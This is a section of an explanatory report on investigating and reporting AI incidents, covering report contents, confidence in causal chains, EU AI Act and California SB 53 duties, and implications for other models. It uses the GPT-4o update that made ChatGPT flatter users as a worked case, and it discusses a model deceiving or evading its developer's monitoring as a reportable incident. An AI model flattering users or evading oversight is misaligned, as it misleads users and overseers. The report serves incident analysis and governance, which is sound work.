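A report on an AI incident should let a reader who was not involved check the reasoning and follow up the actions. It needs:

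- the dates, the harm, and the exact model versions and settings
- the evidence the investigators used, and what they could not get
- the method, where the analysis stopped, and why
- each causal link, with its evidence and a level of confidence
- each action, with its owner, deadline and measure
- the actions that managers rejected, and their reasons
- the results of checking the fix
- other models that may share the cause

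Even the dates in a report need definitions. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template has a field for an end date but doesn't make clear whether this means the end of the fault or of the harm. For the GPT-4o update, the end date could be 27 April, when OpenAI edited the prompt, 29 April, when the rollback finished, or later for a user who had already acted on bad advice.

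IHI considers a review to have failed if its contributing factors lack supporting evidence, it blames individuals, it contains no intermediate or stronger action, or it takes more than 45 days. The 45-day limit is reasonable for a hospital, but retraining experiments can take longer. An AI company could publish its findings on the launch decision within 45 days and add the training results later.

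The table gives a sample finding for the GPT-4o update, based on public evidence. "High" confidence means there is direct evidence and no serious rival explanation. "Moderate" means the evidence favours the link, as with NASA's "probable" causes, and "low" means the link is plausible but untested.

| Causal link | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, not a prompt, made ChatGPT flatter users more | High | A swap test in which the March version flatters as often with the April prompt |
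| The reward for users' approval contributed | Moderate | Retraining without that reward |
| Memory and fresher data contributed | Low | Retraining with different combinations of the changes |
| OpenAI launched because good user tests outweighed testers' unease | High | Internal messages that show another reason, such as a deadline |
| A sycophancy test would have stopped the launch | Low | Records of what managers did after other poor test scores |

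A chain of causes is less certain than any of its links. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that the new version caused the increase. If it did, the investigator is 70% sure that the approval reward contributed, and if both are true, 60% sure that reducing the reward's weight would have prevented the incident. Confidence in the whole chain is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 40%. If the summary were only "the approval reward caused the incident", the people choosing corrective actions would not see this uncertainty.

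### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, allows 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

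Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets the reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes its requirement to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", and adds that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert notes that the template's fields match the information required by Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice. A draft of the code had called for root-cause analysis.

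Draft guidance from the European Commission gave August 2026 as the start of the Article 73 duty, but the EU has since amended the Act and changed some of its dates. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the deadline for most high-risk systems has moved to 2 December 2027, while the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models kept their start date of 2 August 2026. A company with a high-risk system should check the amended text of Article 73 before relying on any of these dates.

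California's law, SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

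The last kind does not require actual harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The deception clause makes the duty to report depend partly on the cause. If a model's activity disappears from the monitoring logs, the incident may not be reportable if the cause was a bug in the logging software, but it might be if the model deliberately evaded the monitor. Investigators may have only 15 days to determine which happened, so they should first secure the records that could help them do that.

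As Sidhu and colleagues describe them, none of these laws or templates prescribes a method of analysis. Under the Commission's template, a company first reports what went wrong and the likely cause, then gives definitive root causes in the final report. Under the OECD's framework, the reporter states whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. A company could complete either one using a five-whys chain or a full CAST analysis.

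On the public evidence, the GPT-4o update would probably not have met the EU or California definition, because its harm is hard to identify. Companies may need another reason to investigate incidents like it, and insurers could provide one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

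### What a finding implies for other models

A bug in one product is weak evidence about other models, so only products that share the faulty code need checking. For example, Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning because of a bug in how it handled idle sessions, and that bug gave no reason to suspect a rival's coding agent.

A model's learned tendency can reach every product built on it, and Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Each business that uses the model should test it with its own system prompt and tools, since these can hide the tendency or make it worse.

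Separately trained models may also share a cause, such as a dataset, a type of reward or text generated by the same older model. Blank and colleagues found that one of OLMo 3's recipes for response pairs also made Tülu 3 more sycophantic, so anyone else who has used that recipe has good reason to test their models for sycophancy.

Another developer that rewards users' approval may not have the same fault, because it may give approval less weight than OpenAI did or have a stronger signal against flattery. The GPT-4o finding is a reason to test that developer's model for sycophancy, and whether the model needs a fix should depend on the result.

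Other developers can run such a test only if they hear about the cause. Peerally and colleagues complain that hospitals often keep their action plans to themselves, and that similar events then recur elsewhere. An AI company can share the test prompts, the scoring rule and a description of the suspected reward without releasing any user data. Results from other models would also help the original investigation. If several models trained with a similar reward are not sycophantic, the reward probably causes harm only in combination with some other condition, which the investigator should look for.
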